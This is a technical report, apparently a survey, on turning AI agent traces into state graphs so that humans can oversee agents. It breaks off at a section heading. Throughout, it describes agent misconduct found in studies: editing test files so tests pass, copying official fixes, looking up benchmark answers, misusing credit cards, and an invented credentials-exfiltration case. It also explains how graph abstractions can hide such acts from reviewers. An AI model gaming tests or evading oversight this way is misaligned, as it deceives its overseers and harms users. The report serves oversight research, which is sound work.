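# Summarizing the behavior of language model agents as state graphs for human oversight

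## What a trace is and what a state graph does to it

A state graph is a diagram that summarizes how a language model agent behaved, often over many runs. Each node stands for a kind of step, such as reading a file or running a test, and each arrow leads from one kind of step to the kind that came next. Researchers build these graphs because people must check whether agents behaved acceptably, and agents produce far more text than people can read. Many of the methods come from process mining, a field that reconstructs business processes from the event records of office software.

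### Agents and their traces

A language model on its own turns text into text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, the scaffold, calls it repeatedly and gives it tools such as a web browser, a command line or a file editor. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, use the word "agent" for a system that pursues a goal autonomously, decides its next step in a loop, and works out for itself how to do the task. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, and a trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results from that run. Other authors call it a trajectory, a transcript or a log.

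*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the record into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts: the task, the rules and the list of tools. Execution is a loop in which the model writes some text at each step, often with its reasoning, and usually calls a tool, whose result or error message goes into the next step. The outputs are the final answer and, in a test, the grade. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds retrieved documents, memory operations and messages between agents to the list.

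Real traces are often incomplete. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems commonly record inputs, results and timings, but fewer record the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. A trace may therefore show an overseer that an agent deleted a directory but not whether anyone had allowed it to, and no later summary can recover a permission that was never logged.

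*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares two short traces of the coding agent SWE-agent repairing the same bug in Django, a web framework, with different language models. With Devstral-Small, the agent took 15 steps: four to find the faulty file, one to write a test that reproduces the bug, three edits, two more edits that failed, another look at the file, a last edit, a run of the test, and two steps to submit. With DeepSeek-V3, it took nine: six to find the file, one edit, and two to prepare and submit the patch. It never ran a test. Both runs fixed the bug with almost the same patch, so a reviewer who sees only the results cannot tell in which run the agent tested its work.

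### Why reading does not scale

Anyone can read nine steps, but many runs are much longer, and there are a lot of them. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026) describes a single run in which an agent had to write a machine learning paper. The run generated about 13 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, about three quarters of an English word) and included 554 tool calls. The agent launched 79 sub-agents, which produced 89% of the text. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about four months of full-time work to read all the text once.

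The number of runs can also be large. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and released logs with 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

Reviewers usually read only a sample of the traces. Dubois and colleagues advise them to read some traces in full, skim the beginning and end of others, and seek out odd ones, such as successes that took suspiciously few steps. This is a good way to learn what a corpus (the whole set of traces under review) looks like, but it can easily miss a rare event. A random sample of 50 traces out of 1,000 has only a 5% chance of including any particular trace.

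Another answer is to have language models read the traces. Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, a report on a system for analyzing agent runs in bulk, objects that calling a model for every trace costs too much at production volumes. Pilditch and colleagues worry that a model that judges traces produces more text to interpret, and that its mistakes can be hard to verify. Neither objection rules the approach out, and many graph builders use language models somewhere in their pipeline. But the objections explain the appeal of a summary that a person can take in at a glance and follow back to the evidence.

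### How much a graph shrinks the record

*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) gives the clearest figures on how much smaller a graph is than its trace. Its corpus holds 3,973 traces from two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, each run with four language models on real software bugs. The average trace has 35,664 lines, or about three million characters. The average graph of a trace has 34.53 nodes and 49.60 arrows, which is roughly one node per thousand lines.

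The average covers a wide spread, though. With Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent's traces average 144,587 lines and their graphs 46.49 nodes, or about 3,100 lines per node. With the same model and tasks, OpenHands has much shorter traces but larger graphs, averaging 2,004 lines and 59.90 nodes, or about 33 lines per node. The most likely reason for the difference is that the two programs write their logs very differently, so a headline compression ratio is a poor measure of how much behavior a graph has condensed.

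In this tool, each node represents a distinct action, and repeated actions share a node. This merging shrinks the graphs by only about 15% on average. Nearly all the rest of the reduction comes from replacing each step's full text with a short label. A reviewer can still click on a node to read the agent's thought, action and observation at each step behind it, but will do so only if the node looks worth opening.

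Each of these graphs covers a single run, so 3,973 graphs with 35 nodes each still make about 137,000 nodes. To summarize a corpus, a builder has to pool the runs into one graph. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) did this for twelve public datasets and got graphs of 7 to 43 states, each small enough to fit on a page.

### From a trace to a graph

Process mining starts from an event log, which *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes as a collection of cases, each an ordered sequence of events. For agents, a case is a run. Events are harder to define, because a raw step is free text and no two steps are quite alike.

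Cho and colleagues write a trace as a sequence of messages, τ = (m₁, …, m_T). A function φ assigns each message a label from a finite set, which turns the trace into a sequence of labels, (φ(m₁), …, φ(m_T)). This report calls φ the abstraction function and a step with its label an event. A state is a class of steps or situations that the summary treats as the same. *Back to the Definition* (2026) gives the simplest form of the rule, in which two situations s and s′ share a node exactly when φ(s) = φ(s′). Any information that φ discards is missing from the graph, so the choice of φ (the subject of the next section) determines much of what a reviewer can see.

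A transition is a move from one state to the next that occurs in at least one trace. In a state graph, states are nodes and transitions are arrows, usually with counts. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes each run as a path through this graph. The simplest kind is the directly-follows graph, which has one node per label and an arrow from a to b wherever b comes immediately after a in some trace. *LLMs that Understand Processes* (2025) also describes a looser relation, eventually-follows, which holds when b comes anywhere after a in the same trace.

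The two Django runs are short enough to convert by hand. Let φ use four labels: "read" for looking at files, "edit" for writing to them, "test" for running a test, and "submit". The Devstral-Small run becomes

read, read, read, read, edit, edit, edit, edit, edit, edit, read, edit, test, submit, submit

and the DeepSeek-V3 run becomes

read, read, read, read, read, read, edit, submit, submit.

What remains is to count neighbors.

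| Transition | Devstral-Small run | DeepSeek-V3 run | Both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| read → read | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| read → edit | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| edit → edit | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| edit → read | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| edit → test | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| edit → submit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| test → submit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| submit → submit | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The pooled graph has four nodes and eight arrows. Dividing each arrow's count by the total count leaving its node gives an estimated probability. Eight transitions leave "edit", and one of them goes to "submit", so the estimated probability of submitting straight after an edit is 1/8. The graph is most useful in cases like this one, where the arrow from "edit" to "submit" lets a reviewer spot an untested patch without reading either trace.

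The graph also loses information. The Devstral-Small run wrote a new test file at step 5 and changed the program at steps 6 to 8, but all four steps are now labeled "edit", as are the two edits that failed. The pooled counts no longer separate the runs. The graph also allows paths that no run took, such as read, edit, read, edit, submit, because it records only pairs of consecutive steps. Cho and colleagues treat this looseness as useful, since a graph that allowed only the observed sequences could not describe the next run. But it also means a reviewer can't treat a path in the graph as proof that any agent followed it.

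### What a reviewer may want to know

Whether such losses matter depends on the reviewer's question. The reviewer may want to know whether a known bad pattern occurs at all (detection), how common it is (prevalence), or whether the corpus contains something bad that nobody has thought to look for (discovery).

For detection, Kirgis and colleagues take the example of a coding agent that deletes databases. Such events are rare, so a person can check every alarm by hand. The search should therefore err on the side of flagging too much, because a miss is worse than a false alarm. This job may not need a graph. If the pattern has a recognizable wording, a text search over the raw traces will find it, and Dar's system keeps the full text of every step for this purpose. Pilditch and colleagues also warn that a label's absence from a graph is only weak evidence that the behavior was absent, since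 the labeling may have missed it.

Estimating how often a behavior occurs takes more care, because false alarms and misses both distort the estimate. In a simulated airline help desk, Kirgis and colleagues counted how often a pushy customer talked the agent into breaking company policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two scored similarly on the benchmark's usual measure of reliable success. A single example of an agent giving in could not have shown that difference.

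Discovering bad behavior in traces is the hard part. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports agents that searched the web for the benchmark itself instead of solving the task, and agents that misused credit cards while booking flights. People found both behaviors only when they inspected the logs with a language model's help. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent made up a phone number, and nobody noticed until a later review.

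Automated judges don't remove the problem. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which a coding agent looked through a project's version history, where it could copy the official fix for its bug. Claude described this as "a routine investigation step" and identified the cheating only after the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit. This is one example with one judge, but in general a check written for known misbehavior can't be relied on to catch unknown kinds. A state graph seems to help here, since nobody has to name a bad pattern before looking at the graph. How much it helps is the main question for the rest of this report.

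### A worked example: 1,000 coding runs

The test case throughout is an invented corpus of 1,000 runs of a coding agent whose job is to fix bugs. The abstraction function uses six labels: "read" for opening a file or listing a directory, "edit" for changing a file, "test" for running the tests, "web" for any web request, "delete" for removing a file or directory, and "submit" for handing in the result. The labels don't include file names, web addresses or contents. With six labels, the directly-follows graph of the whole corpus has at most six nodes and 36 arrows, counting arrows from a node to itself.

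Of the 1,000 runs, 990 are ordinary. The agent reads, edits and tests, often several times, and then submits. In some of these runs it also looks up documentation on the web, and in some it deletes temporary files. The other ten fall into three cases.

In 6 runs of case A, the agent edits the test file instead of the program, so the tests pass but the bug remains. Zhong and colleagues found real agents doing much the same on coding tasks that were deliberately made impossible to solve honestly.

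In case B, 1 run deletes a directory straight after reading it. Nowhere else in the corpus does "delete" come immediately after "read".

In three of the runs in case C, the agent reads a file of credentials, such as passwords or access keys, does normal work for a long time, and then sends the file's contents out in a web request. Every pair of adjacent steps in these runs is also common in the ordinary runs.

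## When two steps count as the same state

The six labels of the worked example can't reveal case A, because rewriting a test file and repairing the program are both recorded as "edit". A seventh label, "edit a test file", would solve this, but case C needs labels for credentials and web addresses, and the next case will need something else. If the abstraction function φ instead kept the full text of each step, almost every step would be its own state and the graph would be almost as long as the traces. A builder can therefore make the mistake of merging steps that differ in a way that matters, or of separating steps whose differences don't matter.

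### Tool names and rules

The simplest φ labels each step with the name of the tool that the agent called. Builders can add a few rules, such as one that labels any shell command containing "pytest" (a program that runs tests) as "test". This method takes almost no computation and always gives the same step the same label, and anyone can check it by reading the rules.

How much is lost by matching actions on name alone depends on the tools. In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent chose the same action when it met the same situation in repeated runs of one task. They ran three language models ten times on each task and used this agreement to predict whether the agent would succeed in at least half of the runs. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a random task that met this threshold scores higher than a random task that didn't (0.5 is guessing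 and 1 is perfect). The average AUROC was 0.811 when actions had to match in both name and arguments (the details the agent passes to a tool), and 0.794 when only the names had to match.

That small gap is an average over very different environments. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the command "go to" makes up 41–60% of all steps, and the name alone doesn't record where the agent went. With GPT-5.4-mini, dropping the arguments cut the AUROC from 0.907 to 0.807. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps by writing code, they called between 173 and 227 different functions, so the names already carried most of the information, and matching on names alone did slightly better. A coding agent that does everything through one command-line tool is an extreme version of the ALFWorld problem, because every step has the same name.

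### When is a merge harmless?

Probability theory has an exact answer to this question. A Markov chain is a process in which the chances of the next state depend only on the current state. Let P(s, t) be the probability of moving from state s to state t, and suppose someone sorts the states into blocks. The chain is *lumpable* with respect to this sorting if, for any two blocks B and C and any two states s and s′ in B,

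Σ_{t ∈ C} P(s, t) = Σ_{t ∈ C} P(s′, t).

All states in a block must have the same probability of moving to any given block, including their own. When this holds, the blocks form a Markov chain, and a graph of the blocks gives the right probability for every path through them.

Computer scientists use a closely related idea, *bisimulation*, for systems with labeled states and with transitions labeled by actions. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same label and, for every action, the same probability of moving by that action into each class of bisimilar states. A looser version, stutter bisimulation, ignores how many times in a row a label repeats. It would suit the two Django runs, one of which began with four reads and the other with six.

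An agent's next step can depend on anything earlier in the run, so the agent isn't a Markov chain over its latest step. If a builder treats the whole history so far as the detailed state, the Markov property holds trivially. φ may then map two histories to the same node if they have the same distribution over futures.

Suppose that in a new corpus of 1,000 runs, the agent first reads a file of credentials in 100 runs and a manual in the other 900. In every run it then makes one edit, and after that it either sends a web request or submits. It sends a web request in 90 of the 100 runs where it read credentials and in 90 of the 900 where it read the manual. The chance of a web request after the edit is therefore 0.9 in the first group and 0.1 in the second. The two edits have different futures, so merging them fails the test and they shouldn't share a node.

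Suppose φ merges them anyway. The graph then has one "edit" node with 1,000 visits. A web request follows 180 of them, so the arrow from "edit" to "web" has probability 0.18. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the following.

| First step | Runs | Runs that then edit and send a web request | Number implied by the merged graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads credentials | 100 | 90 | 18 |
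| Reads manual | 900 | 90 | 162 |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 | 180 |

The total and the count on every arrow are right, but the paths are wrong, and the graph understates how often the alarming one occurs by a factor of five. The graph can also overstate it. If none of the 100 runs that read credentials had sent a web request, the arrow would have a probability of 0.09 and the graph would imply nine possible leaks where there were none. Splitting "edit" into "edit after credentials" and "edit after manual" removes both errors.

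### What the test doesn't protect

Lumpability and bisimulation guarantee correct probabilities only for distinctions that someone has already chosen to keep. For example, any chain is lumpable if all its states are put into a single block, because every state then moves into that block with probability 1. The resulting graph has one node and is accurate for every path, but it is useless.

This is why a merge can pass the test perfectly and still join a safe act to an unsafe one. An agent might delete its own temporary folder in some runs and, in others, delete the user's only copy of some data without noticing. If both acts are labeled "delete" and the agent then runs the tests and submits with the same probabilities, the two states are bisimilar and a builder may merge them. The harm lies in the act and its effects on the user, and neither shows up in what the agent does next. The same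 can happen in Case A, where an agent may run the tests and submit whether it has just edited the test file or the program.

The obvious fix is to add the missing distinction to the labels. Bisimilar states must have the same label, so labeling one of them "delete user data" would prevent the merge. But then someone has to think of user data beforehand, which loses the graph's main advantage for discovery. Bisimulation theory can't solve this problem, because comparing what can happen after each state doesn't determine which acts are harmful.

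The test is also hard to apply to rare situations, because a builder has to estimate futures from the runs at hand. Suppose a web request normally follows a certain kind of step 10% of the time, and an unusual variant of that step occurs in only three runs. Even if the variant has the same future, the chance of seeing no web request in any of the three is 0.9³, or 73%. Three runs are therefore too few to tell whether the variant belongs in the same node. In practice, builders instead merge steps that share an environment or a set of features, or that have similar wording.

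### Matching the environment and the history

In some tasks the environment is a program that can report its exact state, such as the page open in a simulated shop. Two steps then count as the same state if these reports are identical. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) uses this rule in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding the actions that lead to success. The method finds identical environment states across runs of one task and compares the different actions that the agent took there. This needs no extra runs, because the same search page or room comes up repeatedly. *Back to the Definition* uses the same kind of match and reports that more than 60% of steps in ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online store, matched at least one other step.

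But an agent can reach the same page with very different knowledge. In *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, He, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared estimates of an action's value from steps that shared only the current state with estimates from steps that also shared a history. They found a notable bias in the estimates based on the current state alone. Much as in the credentials example, the current state looks the same, but what tends to follow differs.

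Their remedy is to look back a chosen number of steps. For a step at time t, they define the context

C_k(s_t) = (s_{t−k}, …, s_t),

and group steps whose contexts are identical. With k = 0 only the current state counts. Each increase in k can only split groups, so the groups nest inside one another. Longer contexts make the comparison fairer but leave fewer steps to compare. Fan and Liu (2026), in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the cost. When they insisted on matching histories, 33.7% of steps in WebShop and 44.5% in ALFWorld had no usable comparison, either because no other step matched or because all the matching steps had led to the same result.

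Both teams reduce the problem by combining several values of k. He and colleagues give more weight to longer contexts, while Fan and Liu, when they estimate how promising a state is, give more weight to groups with many steps and consistent results. A weighted average works well for a number used in training, but not for a diagram, where each step has to be assigned to a node. A viewing tool could still let a reviewer split a node by what came before it.

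Ma and colleagues take a middle course and keep a summary of the history instead of the history itself. Their state is

z_t = φ(e_t, h_t),

where e_t describes the current environment and h_t records what the agent has learned or done that the environment doesn't show. Two steps share a node only if both parts match exactly. In ALFWorld, e_t contains the latest observation, the agent's location, the object it holds and the commands it may give, and h_t lists the objects it has moved. In AppWorld, e_t is the sequence of successful calls that changed something, and h_t is the set of requests for information that received an answer.

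One of their graphs covers ten successful runs in which an agent had to put a saltshaker in a cabinet. It reduces 60 actions to 11 states and 14 arrows. In the first state, five runs look around and five go straight to a countertop. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 20 agree, so the agreement at this state is 20/45, or 0.44. All ten runs later meet at a second countertop and act identically from there. A reviewer can see at once that the runs differed only in how they searched.

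Agreement measured at matching states also predicted success better than measures that ignore states. Its average AUROC was 0.811, compared with 0.729 for the best of six such measures and 0.769 for the model's stated confidence. However, an agent can make the same mistake every time. Ma and colleagues found WebShop tasks that the agent never solved but approached very consistently, and a graph of those runs would look as orderly as the saltshaker graph.

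For case C, a history summary is the most promising idea so far. If h_t records which files the agent has read, a run that has opened the credentials stays in separate states from then on, and its web request starts from a node that ordinary runs never visit. However, this fragments the graph. With only ten files that an agent may or may not read, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible summaries, and most of those nodes would hold very few runs. A builder could record only whether the agent has read something secret, but that again requires knowing what to look for. Ma and colleagues list wrong merges among the limitations of their method and leave tests of other state definitions to future work.

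### Comparing steps by weighted features

Exact matching fails when the environment can't report a tidy state, as with most command lines and websites. *TraceGraph* (Nian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses partial matches instead. It covers 7,329 traces of five language models on 427 tasks, including software repair, web search and customer service, and builds a separate graph for each task.

First they turn every step i into a set of keys, K_i. The keys record the tool, the type of action, the family of shell command, the files that the action mentions, and whether the step falls in the first, middle or last third of the run. Others record signs of success or error in the first 2,000 characters of the result. The similarity of two steps is then

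sim(i, j) = Σ_{k ∈ K_i ∩ K_j} idf(k) / Σ_{k ∈ K_i ∪ K_j} idf(k).

Without the weights idf(k), this is the Jaccard similarity, the number of shared keys divided by the number of keys that occur in either set. The weight is the *inverse document frequency*, a measure from text search that is higher for rarer keys. Sharing an unusual error in a particular file therefore counts for much more than sharing the action "read".

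In an invented example, the keys for the editing tool and the action "edit" each have weight 1, and each file name has weight 4. An edit to the program and an edit to the test file share the first two keys but differ in the file name. Their plain Jaccard similarity is 2/4 = 0.5, but their weighted similarity is (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 4 + 4) = 0.2. The weighting makes case A less similar to ordinary edits without a hand-written rule about test files.

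They can also merge steps too readily. In one real trace, an agent looked at definitions for Morse code in one step and helper functions for a different cipher in another. TraceGraph merged the two steps because both concerned the same rarely mentioned file. That merge is probably harmless, but adding a new test to a file and deleting the failing test could also produce the same keys, since no key describes what an edit changed.

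Nian and colleagues derive states from similarities by linking two steps if each is among the other's six nearest neighbors. They then divide the network into biconnected components, parts that stay connected when any single step is removed, and treat each component as a state. This gives an average of 16.1 states per task. Two steps in the same state need not resemble each other directly, because a ring of intermediate steps is enough to place them in the same component.

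The graphs depend heavily on the choice of keys. When Nian and colleagues rebuilt the graphs for 150 tasks, the full set of keys gave usable graphs for 146. Action types alone gave far fewer. Tool names alone still gave usable graphs for most tasks, but those graphs showed smaller differences between the five models.

Nian and colleagues also checked the states against human judgment. Two annotators from the team compared 400 pairs of steps, half from the same state and half from different states, without knowing which was which. Excluding pairs they were unsure about, they judged 84.8% of the same-state pairs similar (162 of 191), against 40.2% of the different-state pairs (72 of 179). The gap between these two rates was 89 percentage points on software repair but only 25 on command-line tasks and 29 on web search.

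The states capture something that people recognize, at least for software repair, but only roughly. Annotators judged about one in seven pairs of steps from the same state to be different, and two in five pairs from different states to be similar. The definition of "similar" matters more for oversight. Annotators were told to call two steps similar if they belonged to the same local subtask, way of gathering evidence, way of using tools, or phase of editing and debugging. Deleting a temporary folder and deleting a user's data could easily qualify. The 84.8% is therefore evidence that the states group steps by kind of work, but it doesn't show whether they separate safe steps from unsafe ones.

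### Clustering embeddings

Features still require someone to choose the keys. An *embedding* avoids this by turning a whole text into a long list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. *Back to the Definition* suggests merging two steps when the cosine similarity of their embeddings (a measure of how closely two lists point in the same direction) exceeds a threshold.

*Divergent Paths* uses a more flexible rule. For each step, it embeds the action and the result as separate lists of 3,072 numbers, then joins the lists. It pools the steps from up to 50 runs of one task and applies HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions of points. Each region with at least five steps can become a state, and the algorithm determines the number of states. All steps outside the dense regions go into one extra state. This matters greatly for rare deviations, which a later section discusses.

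The study then tests how much information these states retain about whether a run succeeded. It covers three models on three benchmarks: customer service (τ²-Bench), calling software functions (BFCLv3) and medical diagnosis (AgentClinic). It includes only tasks that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. For each task, the study trained a simple classifier on about 33 runs with known results and used it to predict the results of the rest. One version used only which states a run visited and how often. Another also used each pair of consecutive states, which is the information in the arrows of a directly-follows graph. For comparison, a third used the average of the raw embeddings, without clustering. The last column of the table gives the results for Precog-RM, a network trained on many other tasks to place successful and failed runs far apart.

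| Benchmark | Model | States only | States and transitions | Raw embeddings | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.860 | 0.868 | 0.928 | 0.950 |
| τ²-Bench | Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.911 | 0.930 |
| τ²-Bench | GPT-5-mini | 0.919 | 0.917 | 0.891 | 0.925 |
| BFCLv3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.857 | 0.854 | 0.830 | 0.876 |
| BFCLv3 | Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.908 | 0.915 | 0.926 | 0.923 |
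| BFCLv3 | GPT-5-mini | 0.913 | 0.948 | 0.927 | 0.873 |
| AgentClinic | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.688 | 0.676 | 0.773 | 0.777 |
| AgentClinic | Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.792 | 0.782 | 0.849 | 0.865 |
| AgentClinic | GPT-5-mini | 0.768 | 0.735 | 0.772 | 0.781 |

*AUROC for predicting whether a run succeeded.*

The better of the two state-based classifiers beats the raw embeddings in four of the nine rows, even though clustering reduces each step from 6,144 numbers to the name of one state. The learned representation is best in seven rows. AgentClinic is hard for every method, partly because a model can often guess the diagnosis from its own medical knowledge, so the steps in the trace don't determine the result.

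In the second comparison, adding transitions helped in only three rows, by at most 0.035, and longer sequences of up to five states usually did worse still. The nodes therefore seem to carry nearly all of the graph's information about success. The small number of training runs may explain part of this, since there are far more possible pairs of states than states. Predicting success is also a different task from assessing safety, and case C is entirely about order.

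The clustered states do badly with very few labeled runs. Given one successful and one failed run per task on τ²-Bench, they reach an AUROC of 0.705, compared with 0.751 for raw embeddings and 0.871 for Precog-RM. But on a benchmark absent from its training, Precog-RM did no better than the same network with random weights. It also produces a position in an abstract space, which a reviewer can't read as they would a node called "edit".

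*Divergent Paths* leaves out the agent's written reasoning because adding it lowered the AUROC of the clustered states from 0.916 to 0.852 in the one setting where the reasoning was available, Qwen3-Next-80B on τ²-Bench. That choice is sensible for predicting success but needs particular care in safety work. The reasoning may be the only place where an agent in case A writes that it is changing the test because it can't fix the bug. If the grader relies on that same test, the run also counts as a success, and a φ chosen to predict success would tend to group it with the honest runs.

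## How process mining builds the transitions

An abstraction function labels every step, but a builder still has to decide how to connect the labels. In a directly-follows graph, all steps labeled "edit" share one node, whatever came before them. Other methods give a label several nodes, one for each kind of situation in which it occurs. Most of these methods come from process mining or from automata learning, a branch of computer science that reconstructs simple machines from examples of their behavior.

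### From office records to event logs

When a company buys something, its software records that a clerk created an order, a manager approved it, the goods arrived and someone paid the invoice. The company usually has an official diagram of how this should go, and the records often differ from it. Van der Aalst writes in *Process Mining* that organizations can compare the diagram with the records to tackle problems of performance and compliance. An auditor might look for invoices that someone paid before anyone approved them, much as a person overseeing agents might look for one that submitted a patch before testing it.

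*COMPASS* (Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth, 2025) requires every event in an event log to have a case identifier, a timestamp and an activity. For an agent, the activity is the label that φ assigns. Process discovery then builds a model from the log alone. Conformance checking compares the log with a model of what should happen, and model enhancement adds details such as waiting times.

Office software usually names the activities it logs, so a process miner can often skip the choices that are hardest for someone building an agent graph. *Striking a new balance in accuracy and simplicity* (2021) defines the log as a multiset of traces, so a sequence that occurs 60 times counts 60 times.

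### A directly-follows graph, grown from a tree

Suppose a coding agent leaves 100 traces that contain only three different sequences of labels:

- 60 runs: read, edit, test, submit
- 30 runs: read, edit, test, edit, test, submit
- 10 runs: read, edit, submit

Counting pairs of adjacent steps, as with the two Django runs, produces the directly-follows graph. Building the same graph from a *prefix tree* is slower but makes it easier to see what information the graph loses. In a prefix tree, every distinct beginning of a run has its own node. All 100 runs start with "read" and "edit", so they share those nodes. The tree then branches, with 90 runs going on to "test" and 10 to "submit". Of those 90 runs, 60 submit next and 30 edit and test again before submitting. Including the starting point, the tree has nine nodes, and its only complete runs are the three observed sequences.

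The next step merges all nodes that have the same label. The two "edit" nodes become one, as do the two "test" nodes and the three "submit" nodes. That leaves five nodes, one for each label and one for the start.

| Transition | Count | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| start → read | 100 | 1.00 |
| read → edit | 100 | 1.00 |
| edit → test | 120 | 0.92 |
| edit → submit | 10 | 0.08 |
| test → submit | 90 | 0.75 |
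| test → edit | 30 | 0.25 |

The merge created a loop between "edit" and "test", so the graph also covers runs with three or more rounds of editing and testing, which is a sensible guess about what the agent might do. But the graph also allows the sequence read, edit, test, edit, submit, in which the agent submits an untested change. None of the runs did this, but the probabilities imply that about 2 in every 100 would.

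### Splitting a label by what comes next

An older method, *k-tails*, merges two nodes only if the same sequences of up to k labels can follow them. With k = 1, the first two edits of a run stay separate because "test" or "submit" can follow the first, but only "test" can follow the second. The "test" nodes stay separate for a similar reason. Only the "submit" nodes merge, which leaves seven nodes. This graph rules out the untested second edit, but it also rules out a third round of editing and testing.

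k-tails ignores how often each continuation occurs. *Alergia*, an algorithm from 1994, compares frequencies instead. Suppose the agent visits two nodes n₁ and n₂ times, and a certain label follows f₁ and f₂ times. Alergia treats the nodes as compatible if, for every possible next label,

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂),

and if the nodes that come after them also pass the test. The constant α controls how readily it merges. With α = 0.05 the first factor is 1.36.

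In the example, "submit" follows the first test in 60 of 90 cases and the second test in 30 of 30. The difference is 0.33 and the margin is 0.39, so Alergia merges the two nodes. It also merges the edits, which gives the same five nodes as before. With 1,000 runs in the same proportions, the difference is still 0.33 but the margin shrinks to 0.12. Alergia then keeps the two rounds separate and returns seven nodes, so more data can produce a larger graph.

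This is a practical version of the lumpability test. In the earlier credentials example, the two kinds of edit differed by 0.8 in their chance of leading to a web request. That is far above the margin of 0.18, so Alergia would split the "edit" node. The margin is wider for rare histories. If only three runs share a history, it is at least 0.78, and Alergia will merge those runs with ordinary ones unless their futures are drastically different. It would probably not isolate case C, even with a label for credentials.

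### Heuristic and inductive miners

In all the graphs so far, the agent is in one state at a time, which makes steps with no fixed order hard to represent. Suppose an agent must read the bug report and list the project's files, in either order, before it edits anything. A directly-follows graph has arrows both ways between the two steps, so it also includes paths where the agent alternates between them forever.

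A *Petri net* avoids this. It has boxes for steps and circles that can hold tokens. A step can happen only if every circle leading into it holds a token. The step uses up those tokens and puts a new one in each circle after it. If "read report" and "list files" each have one token before them, and "edit" needs a token from both steps, then both must happen once before the edit, in either order.

Two common algorithms build Petri nets from directly-follows counts. The Heuristics Miner measures how one-sided the traffic between two labels is. *Event Stream-Based Process Discovery using Abstract Representations* (2017) gives the formula, in which |a > b| is the number of times b comes immediately after a:

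a ⇒ b = (|a > b| − |b > a|) / (|a > b| + |b > a| + 1).

In the 100 runs, test ⇒ submit scores 90/91, or 0.99. Edit ⇒ test scores only 90/151, or 0.60, because the agent often goes back from testing to editing. The 1 in the denominator lowers the score of rare arrows. An arrow that occurs once, such as the one from "read" to "delete" in case B, scores at most 0.5.

The Heuristics Miner can also use the looser eventually-follows relation. *Discovering More Precise Process Models from Event Logs* (2017) explains that an analyst can filter out infrequent cases of either relation. The two relations can give very different counts. *Striking a new balance in accuracy and simplicity* gives the example sequence a, a, b, c, b, b, a, b, in which b comes immediately after a only twice, but all four b's come somewhere after an a. Case C needs the looser relation because a long stretch of normal work separates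 the credentials from the web request.

The Inductive Miner looks for a pattern in the directly-follows graph, such as one group of labels always following another or two groups running in parallel. It splits the log along that pattern and repeats this on each smaller log. The resulting net is always *sound*, which means roughly that a run through it can never get stuck before the end. If the algorithm finds no pattern in some part of the log, it allows all of that part's labels in any order.

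### Why traces can't settle the question

These methods disagree about unobserved runs. Van der Aalst's *Discovering Directly-Follows Complete Petri Nets From Event Data* identifies the underlying difficulty: event data contain only positive examples. A log records the sequences that happened, but not which sequences are impossible.

E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that some families of languages cannot be learned from examples alone. In his setting, a learner receives examples of an unknown language (here, the full set of sequences that an agent can produce), and every sequence in the language eventually appears. The learner guesses the language after each example and succeeds if it settles on the right one after changing its guess finitely many times. Gold showed that no learner can succeed on every language in a family that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. The languages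 that finite graphs can describe form such a family.

An agent may have a hidden limit on its rounds of editing and testing. The limit could be any number, or there could be none, and no learner that sees only traces can be sure of settling on the right answer in every case. A learner that always guesses the highest number seen so far will eventually be right about every limited agent, but with an unlimited agent it will keep changing its guess forever. To get the unlimited agent right, it must guess "no limit" after finitely many traces. If the longest of those traces had seven rounds and the limit is in fact seven, no later trace will contradict the guess, and the learner will stay wrong.

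The theorem sets a strict standard, since the learner must identify the exact language in every case, whatever the order of the examples. With randomly sampled runs, a learner can use frequencies to infer a good deal about common behavior, but it still can't infer that a sequence missing from the log is impossible. For a reviewer, a missing arrow therefore means only that nobody has seen the transition.

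Gold's theorem implies that traces alone can't determine how much to merge, so builders need other standards for deciding that. Cho and colleagues conclude from the theorem that every method based on positive examples must trade compression against fitness, but the theorem doesn't cover the size of the graph.

### Four measures of a graph

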